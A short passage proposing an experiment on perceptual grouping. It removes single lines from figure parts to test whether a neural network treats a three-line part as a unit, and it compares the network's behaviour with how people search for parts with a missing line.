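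Showing re-segmentation would also require testing whether the network uses the new units. Researchers could remove one of a part's three lines at a time from new figures. If a copy of the network has learned to treat part A as a unit, removing any one of its lines should weaken the response to A by much more than a third. The copy that learned the other rule should not show this effect. People could take the same test by searching the same figures for parts with a missing line, so researchers could directly compare the units that people and networks learned.
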